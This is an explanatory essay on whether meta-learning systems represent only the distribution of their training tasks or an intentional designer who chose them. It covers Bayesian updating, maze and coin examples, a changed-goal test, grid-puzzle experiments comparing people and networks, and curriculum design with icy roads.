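# Modeling a task distribution versus modeling an intentional task designer

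## Two ways to explain where a set of tasks comes from

Machine-learning researchers often train a single system on many related problems so that it learns to handle new problems of the same kind quickly. If nine in ten of its training puzzles have the answer in the top row, the system will learn to look there first. It may have learned only how often each kind of puzzle turns up, or it may represent someone who chose the puzzles and whose aims and beliefs explain the choice. The difference matters mainly when the person choosing the puzzles changes their mind. The question of which one a system has learned comes up in reinforcement learning, the psychology of teaching, and AI safety. In AI safety, it bears on whether a system with narrow training could come to reason about the people who train it.

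### Tasks, priors and updating

A *task* is one problem that a learner faces, with hidden features, usually written θ (theta), that the learner must find out. The standard example is the two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with two levers that pay out at different rates, where θ is which lever is better. The *task distribution*, P(θ), gives how often each kind of task occurs. If the left lever is better on 70% of machines, P(left) is 0.7.

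A *meta-learner* is a system that trains across many tasks so that it learns each new one quickly. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot cook working in a stranger's kitchen, where the pots may be in any cupboard. Training the robot from scratch in every home would be slow and possibly dangerous, and a robot trained in only one kitchen would learn behaviour suited to that kitchen. A meta-learner trains in many kitchens and learns how to find things in a new one. This takes far more training data at the outset, and the robot may perform worse in places unlike any it trained in.

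The *learned prior* is what such a system expects of a new task before it has any evidence about that task. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a prior. Multiply the prior probability of each possible θ by the probability of the evidence if that θ were the true one, then rescale so that the results add up to one:

P(θ | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | θ) × P(θ)

The result is the *posterior*, which serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence. Suppose the better lever wins on three pulls in four and the worse on one in four. The learner pulls the right-hand lever and wins. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 for "left is better" and 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 for "right is better". Rescaled to sum to 1, these give the right-hand lever a 56% chance of being the better one, and a second win on it raises that to 79%.

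*Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference* (Humplik, Galashov et al., 2019) models a reinforcement-learning problem in which a hidden task is drawn from a distribution p(w) at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the end. To act optimally, an agent needs only the current state and its posterior over tasks. The distribution p(w) doesn't depend on what the agent did on earlier tasks. Humplik and colleagues note that researchers usually design the task distribution, so during training they can give the network that learns this posterior a description of the true task. The agent's posterior covers only the possible tasks, and doesn't represent the designer who chose them.

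### The maze example

Suppose a learner runs a series of mazes, each with one exit on the left or right. Before entering each maze, it guesses a side and heads that way. It guesses "right" in 100 mazes, and the exit is on the left in 80 of them. One explanation, the left rule, is that the exit is on the left 80% of the time. Another, the opposite rule, is that the exit is opposite the learner's guess 80% of the time. Both rules give these results the same probability, 0.8^80 × 0.2^20, so another thousand mazes with the same guess would not help tell them apart.

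Now the learner switches to guessing "left", and in 8 of the next 10 mazes the exit is on the right. These ten results have a probability of 0.2^8 × 0.8^2 under the left rule and 0.8^8 × 0.2^2 under the opposite rule, so they favour the opposite rule by 4^6, or 4,096 to 1. A learner that at first thought the opposite rule a thousand times less likely than the left rule would now think it about four times as likely.

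A *distribution model* represents only the task distribution, not why the tasks are distributed that way. A *selection model* represents the rule that picks the tasks, including any dependence on the learner, without attributing a goal to anyone.

The figure of 4,096 compares only these two rules, and the distribution might have changed by itself. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience laboratories, built a task with changes of that sort, described in *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice*. A mouse turns a small wheel to bring a striped patch from the left or right of a screen to the centre. In the full version of the task, the patch appears on the left with probability 0.8 in some blocks of trials and 0.2 in others. Blocks last 51 trials on average and alternate regardless of what the mouse does. On some trials, according to *A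 brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, the patch has no contrast, and a mouse that does better than chance on those is relying on its prior for the block.

A learner used to such blocks could attribute the change in its mazes to a new block. But the new block would have to begin at the very maze where the learner changed its guess, a coincidence of roughly one in fifty if blocks last about fifty mazes. Odds of fifty to one are much weaker than 4,096 to 1. The learner can strengthen the evidence by changing its guess several more times at irregular moments, because each change that the exits follow multiplies the odds again.

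Selection models resemble formal models of predictions that change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of traffic predictions, which influence traffic. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) represents this effect with a distribution map, a function from a deployed model's parameters to the data distribution that results from deploying it. In one of its examples, a model predicts pupils' success partly from the number of books at home, and families respond by buying books. The families act with a purpose, but the map represents only the combined effect of their choices on the data.

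### Adding a purpose

A *designer model* represents an agent whose goals and beliefs explain which tasks, examples or rewards it chose. The opposite rule needs no such agent. A few lines of code could carry it out, and a learner might know that code by heart without knowing why it was written. Pinto, Koay and colleagues (2018) used similar code in *An Accumulation-of-Evidence Task Using Visual Pulses for Mice Navigating in Virtual Reality*. Their mice ran down a virtual T-shaped maze and turned towards the side on which more towers had appeared. A program tracked each mouse's errors over its past 40 trials of each type, counting recent ones more heavily, and made right-hand trials more likely when the mouse had been getting those wrong. The researchers used this arithmetic to correct a mouse's bias towards one side.

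A learner that has worked out the builder's purpose can make predictions that it couldn't make from the opposite rule. Suppose the builder of the mazes wants the learner to practise its weak side, and after practice the learner gets out equally fast whichever side the exit is on. The learner must still name a side before going in. Under the opposite rule, the exit will still be opposite its guess four times in five. But a builder with this purpose no longer has a reason to favour either side, and will split the exits about evenly or move on to harder mazes. The International Brain Laboratory did something similar when training mice. Early in training, after a mouse made an error on an easy trial, the laboratory usually showed the same patch on the same side again. It dropped these repeat trials once the mouse was proficient.

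A designer model does not always have this advantage. The program that Pinto and colleagues used responds to errors, so a learner that had memorised its formula would also expect an even split after mastery, without modelling anyone's purpose. A detailed enough model of the mechanism can predict any one change as well as a designer model can.

When tasks depend on the learner's behavior, that dependence does not reveal its purpose either. Harré (2018), in *Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games*, analysed many thousands of rounds of matching pennies that three rhesus monkeys had played against a computer. In this game one player wins when the two choices match and the other wins when they differ. The computer looked for biases in a monkey's past choices and countered them to keep the monkey's rewards down. To a monkey that always chose "right", this would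 look much like a trainer correcting a side bias. The difference would appear later, because a trainer eases off as the learner improves, while an opponent exploits any pattern that remains. According to *Neural correlates of economic game playing*, the monkeys began choosing both options equally often once the computer exploited their bias, and their successive choices became harder to predict once it exploited patterns between those too. Reward alone could have caused these changes, so they don't show that the monkeys saw the computer as an adversary.

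### The changed-goal test

If single predictions can mislead, a better test is to change the chooser's goal, knowledge or options, tell the system about the change, and check whether it adjusts its predictions correctly.

The changed-goal test draws on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider. The definition is related to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. It concerns whether the chooser is an agent, while the changed-goal test checks whether a learner's model represents the chooser as one.

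Kenton and colleagues distinguish a system from the process that created it, which helps with cases like the mouse maze. If someone rewires a heater to cool the room, the existing thermostat will not adapt, though its makers would have built it differently had they known. On Kenton and colleagues' account, the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. By the same reasoning, the designer behind a bias-correcting program is the group of researchers who wrote it and can replace it.

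For the mazes, the three models give these predictions for the next exit:

| What the learner knows | Left rule | Opposite rule | Builder who wants it to practise its weak side |
|---|---|---|---|
| It always guesses "right" | left, 80% | left, 80% | mostly left |
| It has switched to always guessing "left" | left, 80% | right, 80% | mostly right |
| It guesses "right" and is now equally good on both sides | left, 80% | left, 80% | about even |
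| It guesses "right", and the builder now wants it to impress visitors | left, 80% | left, 80% | mostly right |

Only the last column responds to the news about visitors, and it does so before a single new maze has arrived.

Changes to what the builder knows or can do are harder to interpret. Suppose the builder can no longer see the learner's guesses. A learner that knew that the opposite rule takes its guesses as input could work out that exits will stop tracking them. A learner with a designer model would expect the builder to look for another sign of weakness, such as running times, and keep favouring the weak side. Similarly, if the left-hand doors jam, the builder may find another way to make the learner turn left. In both cases, the evidence for a designer model is that the learner expects the builder to pursue the same goal by new means.

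Responding correctly to one change of goal proves little, since a system might have met that change in training. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that keeps its losses within a bound across a large set of shifts in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. If a system responds correctly to many unfamiliar changes of goal, it is therefore hard to explain its success by memorisation.

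### Why a hierarchy of priors does not pass by itself

Some models already have a hidden variable above the task distribution, which could be mistaken for a designer. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) uses Nelson Goodman's example of bags of marbles. After seeing twenty bags, ten all white and ten all black, its model needs only one black marble from a new bag to expect that nearly all the rest are black. This inference depends on two upper-level quantities: α, which is small when each bag tends to a single colour, and β, the average mix of colours across all the bags. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (Baxter, 2020) gives the general scheme, in which the learner starts with a *hyper-prior*, a distribution over possible task distributions, and revises it by Bayes' rule as tasks come in.

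*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) presents such hierarchies as an account of how a learner gets its priors, which is by inference from experience across many settings. They do not explain why the tasks are as they are. Suppose that a factory fills each bag with one colour because its customers ask for that, and that the customers then start asking for mixtures. A learner with only α and β cannot use this news, and will expect uniform bags until it has opened enough mixed ones to raise α. A learner that models the designer would change its expectation as soon as it heard the news.

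In a designer model, the top variable is linked to the tasks through an agent that chooses the option it believes will best serve its goal. A hierarchy of priors that includes this choice is a designer model, but relabelling α "the factory's goal" without adding the choice would change nothing.

### Three costs

One disadvantage of modeling the designer's choice is that it requires extra inference. Cognitive scientists call this reasoning inverse planning, because it works backward from an agent's actions to its goal. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) explains that the observer does this by imagining how an agent with each possible goal would have planned. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) lists the parts: a prior over goals, a prior over states of the world, a rule for how the agent's beliefs change, and a choice rule under which costlier actions are exponentially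 less likely. The observer then weighs every combination of goal and beliefs against what the agent did. In the mazes, a distribution model needs only a tally of left and right exits, and the opposite rule needs a tally for each guess. A designer model that allows three goals, two states of knowledge and two sets of options must consider twelve possible builders.

A designer model needs a particular kind of extra data. Baxter shows that the information needed per task to learn n tasks, with m examples of each, grows roughly as ½ log m × (a + b/n), where a counts the parameters specific to each task and b counts those that all tasks share. As n grows, the b/n term shrinks toward zero, so a distribution model needs less information per task with every additional task. Additional tasks from a designer whose aims and circumstances never change don't help a designer model in the same way. To tell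 one purpose from another, the learner needs cases in which something about the designer differs, or some other source of information, such as a written description of what the designer wants.

*Extra capacity* is the capacity a system needs to represent goals, beliefs and planning, beyond what the tasks themselves require. Baxter points out that a learner of this sort can never get beyond the candidates it starts with. If every candidate in the hyper-prior is a fixed distribution, no number of mazes will lead it to the opposite rule, let alone to a builder. A large neural network may well have the extra capacity, but training will push it to model a builder only if that improves its score, which never happens on mazes with a fixed 80% of exits on the left.

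## Meta-learners trained on bandits, sequences and grid puzzles

When tasks are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the best a learner can do is know that distribution and update on it by Bayes' rule. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) explains why ordinary training pushes a network with memory towards this behaviour, even though Bayes' rule isn't built in. Later experiments tested how close small networks come to it, and whether they learn the rules puzzle-makers use or only the patterns those rules produce.

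### From prediction errors to Bayes' rule

Researchers can train a network to predict coin tosses. For each training sequence, they draw a bias θ from P(θ) and toss a coin with that bias ten times. The network never receives θ. Before each toss it gives a probability of heads, and after the toss it receives the result. Its *memory*, a list of numbers, changes after every toss, while its *weights*, the settings that training adjusts, stay the same until the sequence ends. The memory then returns to its starting value for the next coin.

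The penalty for each toss is the *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual result. Giving 90% to what happens costs 0.11, and giving it 10% costs 2.30. Over a whole sequence τ (tau), the penalties add up to −log π(τ), where π(τ) is the probability that the network gives to the sequence. The average penalty over all coins and all sequences is

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_τ P(τ | θ) × (−log π(τ))

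The penalty itself doesn't contain θ, so one can add up over the coins first. This gives the overall probability of each sequence, P(τ) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(τ | θ), and the average penalty becomes

−Σ_τ P(τ) log π(τ)

This sum is smallest when π(τ) equals P(τ) for every sequence, which is a standard result in information theory. The best possible network therefore gives each sequence exactly the probability it has when coins come from P(θ).

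That may sound like a fixed average, but it produces predictions that adapt to the evidence. The probability of the next toss is the probability of the past tosses followed by that toss, divided by the probability of the past tosses alone. For coins this works out as

P(next toss | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) × P(next toss | θ)

Statisticians call this the *posterior predictive distribution*. It averages the predictions for every possible coin, weighting each by how probable that coin is after the tosses so far.

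Counting sequences shows how a network can reach this result without calculating a posterior. Suppose that half of 1,000 training coins land heads three times in four, and the other half land heads one time in four. About 375 sequences from the first half and 125 from the second will begin with heads. Three quarters of these 500 sequences come from heads-heavy coins, as Bayes' rule predicts. The second toss is also heads in about 62.5% of the 500, so the network minimizes its log loss on that toss by giving heads a probability of 62.5%. Ortega and colleagues describe such training data as already filtered by Bayes' rule, so the network only has to fit frequencies.

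The learned prior determines how far one result moves the prediction. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the best prediction after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so after a single head the learner should give the next head a probability of 2/3. If the biases instead follow a Beta(10,10) distribution, a bell-shaped curve centered on one half, most coins land heads between 30% and 70% of the time. The best prediction is then (h + 10)/(n + 20), which is 11/21, or about 52%, after one head. After ten heads in a row, the two learners should give 92% and 67%, even if they differ only in the coins they trained on.

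Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses and plotted how its memory changed. An exact predictor only has to store two numbers, the count of heads and the count of tails. Heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads therefore lead to the same state, and the possible states form a lattice. The plot of the network's memory showed a very similar lattice.

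Priors matter most when several explanations fit the evidence equally well. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. The next number could be 5, but it could also be 29, because the formula t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 29. Only a prior can favour 5, and a meta-learner gets its prior from how often each kind of sequence appeared in its training.

A poor prior does limited damage if the learner considers the true explanation at all. If the learner initially gives the truth a probability of 1 in 1,000, its total log loss will exceed that of someone who knew the truth from the start by at most log 1,000. That is about the log loss from predicting ten tosses of a fair coin, and it doesn't grow with the length of the sequence.

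In a bandit, the learner's choices affect what evidence it gets. Ortega and colleagues describe two ways to train a network for this. One is to train it to predict what an expert who knew the better lever would do. The network then does best by pulling each lever with the posterior probability that it is the better one, which is called *Thompson sampling*. On the two-armed machine described earlier, one win on the right-hand lever gave it a 56% chance of being the better one, so a Thompson sampler would pull it 56% of the time. The other way is to train on reward alone, which pushes the network towards the *Bayes-optimal policy*, the one that earns the most on average across the task distribution. On this machine, both levers give the same amount of information, so after that win the Bayes-optimal policy always pulls the right-hand lever.

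### Comparing trained networks with exact Bayesian agents

The derivation describes the result of perfect training, which real training may not reach. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on 14 tasks for which they could calculate the Bayes-optimal answer. Ten were prediction tasks with coins, three-sided dice and two kinds of continuous measurement, and four were two-armed bandits. Each task lasted 20 steps, and they trained ten networks on each.

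The researchers gave the trained networks and the exact Bayesian agents the same observations, and the two made nearly identical predictions. For bandits they compared rewards instead, because different policies can be equally good, and the rewards were nearly identical too. In the examples shown, the match also held for 30 steps, ten more than the networks had trained on.

Two systems can behave alike but work differently inside, so Mikulik and colleagues also tested whether one could replace the other. They fed both systems the same history, recorded their internal states, and trained a small network to translate the first system's states into the second's. They then put the translated state into the second system and checked whether its output matched the first's. If the outputs match at every step, the second system *simulates* the first.

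The exact agents simulated the trained networks very well, so a network's memory contained the counts that Bayes' rule needs. The networks sometimes simulated the exact agents poorly. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks stored more than they needed. An exact agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network's states may differ. In that case, no translator can turn the exact agent's single state into both of the network's.

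A weakness of the simulation test is that, on bandits, the states of untrained networks translated into the exact agent's states about as well as those of trained networks did. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network gives almost every history a distinct memory state, from which a translator can recover nearly anything. Similar states are therefore weak evidence of similar computation unless the outputs also match.

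Mikulik and colleagues also found that, during training, networks with different random starting weights behaved differently at first but all moved towards the Bayes-optimal policy. They conclude that this policy is a *fixed point* of training, so further training leaves it unchanged. Their evidence comes from simple tasks, and they warn that on harder tasks the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may not reach it. When they replaced the networks' memory with a short window of recent observations, performance dropped sharply.

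### Rules and the patterns they leave

A network can match the task distribution without learning how the tasks were generated. Coin-flipping tasks can't distinguish the two kinds of learning, because a learner only needs to count heads and tails. *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2020) uses a puzzle that can distinguish them.

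The player sees a 7 × 7 board of covered tiles with one red tile uncovered. Each click uncovers a red or a blue tile, and the aim is to find all the red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. A small set of rules, called a *grammar*, builds each board by starting from one red tile and extending it into a chain, a tree or a loop, with a 50% chance of stopping after each extension.

For comparison, the researchers made boards with similar statistics that didn't come from the grammar. They trained a separate network to predict a hidden tile's colour from the other 48, which it did with about 99% accuracy. Then they started from a board of random colours and had this network choose a new colour for each tile in turn, going over the board 20 times. The resulting boards had about the same balance of red and blue as the grammar boards, and neighbouring tiles matched about as often,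 but many contained shapes that the grammar could never produce.

Kumar and colleagues tested 25 people on each kind of board, with 24 boards per person and no practice. They trained networks for a million games, some on grammar boards and others on matched boards, and tested them on new boards of the same kind. People did better on the grammar boards, while the networks did better on the matched boards (p < 0.0001 for both differences).

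People outperformed these networks on both kinds of board. The researchers then added a convolutional layer, which processes neighbouring tiles together. The new networks beat people on the matched boards but still did worse on the grammar boards, so their disadvantage depended on how the researchers had made the boards.

People's play also suggests that they worked out the rules. On grammar boards, they found red tiles at a higher rate in the second half of a game than in the first, as expected if they had identified the shape and were completing it. The networks' rate did not rise. In one example, people made no mistakes once they had recognised a chain, while the networks kept trying tiles to the side. People also did better on matched boards that happened to fit the grammar than on other matched boards, while the networks did about equally well on both.

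### A larger replication

*Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with more rules and more kinds of network, and found the same overall pattern, with exceptions. It used eight rules, including symmetry, rectangles, pyramids, zigzags and a shape that appears twice on the board. It tested 800 people. For each rule, 50 people were tested on the rule's boards and 50 on the matching boards.

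They also tested four types of network. The LSTM is the recurrent network with memory cells from the earlier study, and the episodic planning network adds a store of past steps to the LSTM. The transformer is the design behind today's large language models, and CoRelNet computes how similar each pair of tiles is. The t statistic in the table is the difference relative to its uncertainty, and researchers usually treat values above about 2 as significant.

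| Player | Did better on | t statistic |
|---|---|---|
| People | boards made by a rule | 13.8 |
| LSTM | matched boards | 4.9 |
| Episodic planning network | matched boards | 5.1 |
| Transformer | matched boards | 8.9 |
| CoRelNet | matched boards | 3.5 |

The figure for people comes from a larger sample, so its size isn't directly comparable with the others. Results also varied by rule, which the averages don't show. The LSTM did better on the rule-made boards than on the matched ones for rectangles and crosses, so it may have learned something close to those rules. People did no better on symmetrical boards than on the matched ones, perhaps because the symmetry was hard to see when most of the tiles were covered.

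In another test, the researchers gave matched boards to networks trained only on rule-made boards. A player that relied on a rule should do worse when boards break it. For some rules, these networks did at least as well on the matched boards as on new boards that followed the rule. This fits Kumar and colleagues' explanation that the networks had learned the patterns both kinds of board share.

A neural network made the matched boards, which complicates their explanation. The boards probably contain regularities that neural networks pick up easily, which could give other networks an advantage on them. That would still be a difference between people and networks, but it would be weaker evidence about whether networks can learn rules.

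### Teaching networks the human pattern

Other training signals can make a network's results resemble people's. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) first collected boards that reflect what people expect. They showed participants a 4 × 4 board with one tile covered and asked which colour would make the board follow "a very simple rule". The next participant received the resulting board with a different tile covered, and this continued for many rounds. The researchers kept the 500 boards that came up most often and made control boards with a neural network as before.

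An ordinary meta-learner that had trained on the human boards still did better on the control boards. The researchers then trained new networks to play the game and, at the same time, to predict a numerical summary of a description of the hidden board. They compared several kinds of description:

| What the network also had to predict | Did better on |
|---|---|
| Nothing | control boards |
| People's written descriptions | human boards |
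| Automatic descriptions that list each red tile's position | control boards |
| Programs that draw the board, with reusable parts | human boards |
| Programs that draw the board, without reusable parts | no significant difference |

The *reusable parts* are short routines, such as one that draws a U shape. The DreamCoder system finds routines that recur across many programs and adds them to its library. People do something similar when they call a pattern a "U shape" instead of listing its tiles. Boards that people could describe briefly tended to have short programs when DreamCoder could build a library, which suggests that its library captured some of the same concepts people use.

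Networks trained with people's descriptions did better on the human boards and slightly worse on the control boards than a network trained without descriptions. If the extra training had made them better players in general, they should have improved on both. The change was specific to the kind of structure that people use, as Kumar and colleagues had predicted.

All these networks were small, and researchers trained them from scratch on one kind of puzzle between 2020 and 2022. The replication left open the possibility that a simple design might learn abstract rules from much more data. It also listed several tests on which networks of the time struggled, including the ARC grid puzzles. A high score on such a test doesn't show whether a model found the rule behind each puzzle, but researchers could check this by testing the same model on matched puzzles.

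### How the tasks are made and why

A network that learned every rule would learn only how the boards are made. Four of the eight rules in the replication, including the one that copies a shape, drew on *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who had devised such patterns to be hard for simple neural networks. A network that learned the copying rule could complete every copy board, but it couldn't infer that the researchers had borrowed the idea from work on patterns that are hard for networks.

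For the changed-goal test, suppose the researchers had wanted boards on which networks would do well. They would probably have dropped some of these rules and kept rectangles and crosses. A learner with a designer model could predict this change just from being told the new goal. A learner that knew all eight rules but had no designer model would have no basis for predicting which ones would be dropped. Its knowledge of the rules is still a distribution model, though a more compact one than a list of patterns.

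The same holds for networks that learned from people's descriptions. The participants who made the 4 × 4 boards had an aim, because the researchers had asked them for a simple rule. But the network can benefit from the boards and descriptions without representing that request or the participants.

### Two designers with the same distribution

The derivation also explains why training on fixed tasks gives a network no reason to model the designer's intentions. The average penalty depends on the tasks only through P(θ) and P(τ | θ). Suppose Maya and Tom each train a network on coins whose biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Maya chose this spread because she wants a network that can cope with any coin, while Tom copied it from a textbook without thinking. Any given set of weights has the same average penalty in both cases, so the same behaviour is optimal. After one head, both networks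 should give the next head a probability of 2/3.

The tosses also give no evidence about whether Maya or Tom is in charge, no matter how many there are. Any set of results is equally probable under both. Even a note from Maya explaining her aim wouldn't improve the network's predictions.

This doesn't prove that such a network has no model of its designer. The log loss doesn't penalize storing unnecessary information, and Mikulik and colleagues' networks seem to have kept track of the order of tosses when only the counts mattered. A large enough network could likewise represent a coin-maker even though its predictions don't require it. The changed-goal test couldn't reveal this, because these networks take in only observations and rewards, so nobody can tell them that the coin-maker's goal has changed.

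Some task distributions have no designer. Ortega and colleagues show that meta-learning can arise when a network learns from a single long stream of data that nobody divided into tasks. A network with a finite number of memory states must eventually return to a state it has been in before. The data between two visits to that state then works like a separate task, and the condition of the data source at the first visit serves as θ. The network can acquire a prior over these accidental tasks. Ortega and colleagues consider this a safety problem, because engineers can't easily control what such a network learns to do.

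People can infer something about the distribution designers chose from the trained network's predictions. For example, if a network gives heads a probability of 11/21 after seeing one head, its designers probably trained it mostly on coins that were close to fair. The same applies to TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Frank Hutter's group at the University of Freiburg first released it in 2022 and has since extended it to larger tables. The group trained it on millions of artificial tables generated from random networks of cause and effect, with simpler networks more likely. Given a table of patients' measurements with some diagnoses missing, TabPFN predicts the missing ones without further training.

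An outsider could infer from TabPFN's predictions that its makers gave more weight to simple causes. They might have done this because they think real tables tend to have simple causes, or because simple networks are easier to generate. The best prediction is the same in either case, so training did not reward TabPFN for representing its makers' motives.

### Where the argument stops

The argument assumes that a network trains on enough tasks to learn their distribution. Suppose a learner has seen only three coins, all fair. Even if one coin in ten is a trick coin that always lands heads, there is a 73% chance that the first three will be fair, so the learner has little evidence about how common trick coins are. It would help to know whether the coins came from a mint or a magic shop, because the learner could then use what the supplier wants to sell to estimate how common trick coins are.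 A learner with experience of hundreds of mints and magic shops could instead store a separate prior for each kind of supplier.

The argument also assumes that the distribution stays the same, which Ortega and colleagues call restrictive and unrealistic. If the supplier of nearly fair coins switches to trick coins, a learner with the Beta(10,10) prior will still assign only a 67% probability to heads after seeing ten heads in a row. Further training on the new coins would eventually correct this, but a learner with a designer model could adjust just from being told about the switch, as in the factory and marbles example.

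Finally, the derivation assumes that the tasks don't depend on the learner, because adding up over the coins first works only if P(θ) is the same whatever the network does. Ortega and colleagues suggest breaking this assumption to train learners that avoid risk, by changing the mix of tasks according to the learner's performance.

In an extreme case, suppose the trainer has every kind of coin available and always picks the one with the highest average penalty for the network. A network that always predicts 50% gets the same penalty on every coin. Any other strategy does worse on some coin, since no prediction beats 50% on a fair one. The best prediction after one head is therefore 1/2, whereas it was 2/3 when the coins were drawn at random from an even spread.

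Here the right answer depends on how the trainer picks coins, so a model of the trainer could help a learner work it out. But a network could also reach 50% through trial and error in training, without representing the trainer at all. The same question arises more realistically with a driving agent whose teacher picks icy roads because the agent drives badly on them.

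## A driving agent whose teacher picks icy roads

If a driving agent trains in a simulator on roads drawn at random, it may meet too little ice to learn how to handle it. In *unsupervised environment design*, a program called the *teacher* instead picks roads according to how well the driving agent, the *student*, is doing. Unlike in the coin experiments, the task distribution then depends on the learner, and the student can misjudge how common ice is.

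### How the teacher chooses

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) introduced the method. The developer supplies a simulator with some settings left open, such as the positions of walls, and the teacher fills them in. Formally, a teacher is a function from the student's current policy to a distribution over settings. A teacher that draws settings at random fits this definition, but it rarely produces anything as structured as a maze. A teacher that picks the settings where the student scores lowest tends to build mazes with no route to the goal.

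*Regret* avoids both problems. It is the best score any policy could get in an environment, minus the student's score. A maze with no solution has zero regret, since no policy could do better, and so does a maze the student has mastered. A teacher that maximizes regret therefore looks for environments that the student fails but could solve.

The best possible score is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues approximate it with a second agent, the antagonist, which practises on the same environments. Their method, PAIRED, estimates regret as the antagonist's score minus the student's. Training rewards the teacher and the antagonist for making this difference large, and the student for making it small. If none of them can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the student's worst-case regret is as small as possible. Training doesn't always reach this point. In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended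 Worlds*, Jiang (2023) found that PAIRED often settled on simple tracks in a car-racing game that happened to suit the antagonist.

*Prioritized level replay* generates environments at random, without an antagonist. It estimates the student's regret in each one from errors in the student's predictions of its own score, and stores the environments with the highest estimates for further practice. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) aims to improve this estimate. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead favours environments that the student solves some of the time but has not mastered. Its *learnability* score is p(1 − p), where p is the student's chance of success. The score is highest when p is 50% and zero for environments the student always or never solves.

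Choosing practice this way can improve results. In *DeliveryGym* (2026), simulated delivery agents practised the skills they had just done badly on, such as obeying traffic rules and handling several orders at once. After 100 training updates, they earned 18% more than agents whose practice was spread evenly. They also earned 14% more than agents that spent as much time on targeted practice but on randomly chosen skills, so adapting to the agent's weaknesses helped.

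### When too much ice does harm

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, use icy roads to illustrate a drawback of letting a teacher choose the training environments. Ice is rare on real roads and hard to spot, but a teacher may pick many icy roads because the student handles them badly. The student may then learn to treat ice as common and drive very slowly even in fair weather. They call this *curriculum-induced covariate shift*, a mismatch between training and real use caused by the choice of training environments.

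Let θ be the hidden state of the road and τ everything the student has seen and done so far. The value of a policy π on real roads, given τ, is its value for each possible θ, weighted by how probable that θ is:

V_real(π | τ) ∝ Σ_θ P_real(θ) × P(τ | θ) × V(π | τ, θ)

The value in training has the same form, with the teacher's frequencies in place of the real ones:

V_train(π | τ) ∝ Σ_θ P_train(θ) × P(τ | θ) × V(π | τ, θ)

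The shift does harm if the two formulas favour different policies for some τ.

Suppose the student must choose a speed for each road. Driving slowly earns 4 points on any surface, while driving fast earns 10 points on a dry road and loses 40 on an icy one. If the chance of ice is p, driving fast earns 10 − 50p on average, so it is better only when p is below 12%. On real roads p is 5%, so driving fast earns 7.5 on average. If the teacher makes half the training roads icy, driving fast loses 15 on average, and the student learns to drive slowly.

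Now the agent also has a clue, the frost that appears on the verge of 80% of icy roads and 20% of dry ones. Some icy roads, but no dry ones, also have a warning sign.

| What the student sees | Chance of ice on real roads | Driving fast earns | Chance of ice in training | Driving fast earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No frost | 1.3% | 9.4 | 20% | 0 |
| Frost | 17% | 1.3 | 80% | −30 |
| Warning sign | 100% | −40 | 100% | −40 |

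Driving slowly always earns 4 points, so a student that sees frost or a sign should slow down both in training and on real roads. If it sees neither, it should drive slowly in training but fast on real roads. Since 77% of real roads have neither, a student trained with this teacher loses about 4 points per real road on average.

Over-sampling is harmless when τ determines θ, as in the warning sign example. Only one term of the sum then remains, and the prior no longer affects which policy is best. Jiang and colleagues show that, as long as training includes everything that occurs in reality, the shift can change the best policy only where the student is still uncertain about θ. That uncertainty may be impossible or impractical to remove.

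*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which over-sampling helps. A mouse searches mazes for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner. Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in one maze in 1,000, and scores run from 0 to 1. A policy that heads for the corner and ignores the cheese then loses at most 0.001 on average, so ordinary training could settle on it. A teacher that maximizes regret would pick the mazes where this policy fails. The paper proves that a policy within a small margin of the lowest worst-case regret is within the same margin of the best score on any mix of mazes. In its experiments, policies trained by regret-based teachers made the mistake less often than those trained on randomly sampled mazes, though the teachers didn't always prevent it. A surplus of unusual mazes doesn't mislead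 the policy because the proof assumes it can see the whole maze, including the cheese, whereas a driving agent can't see black ice.

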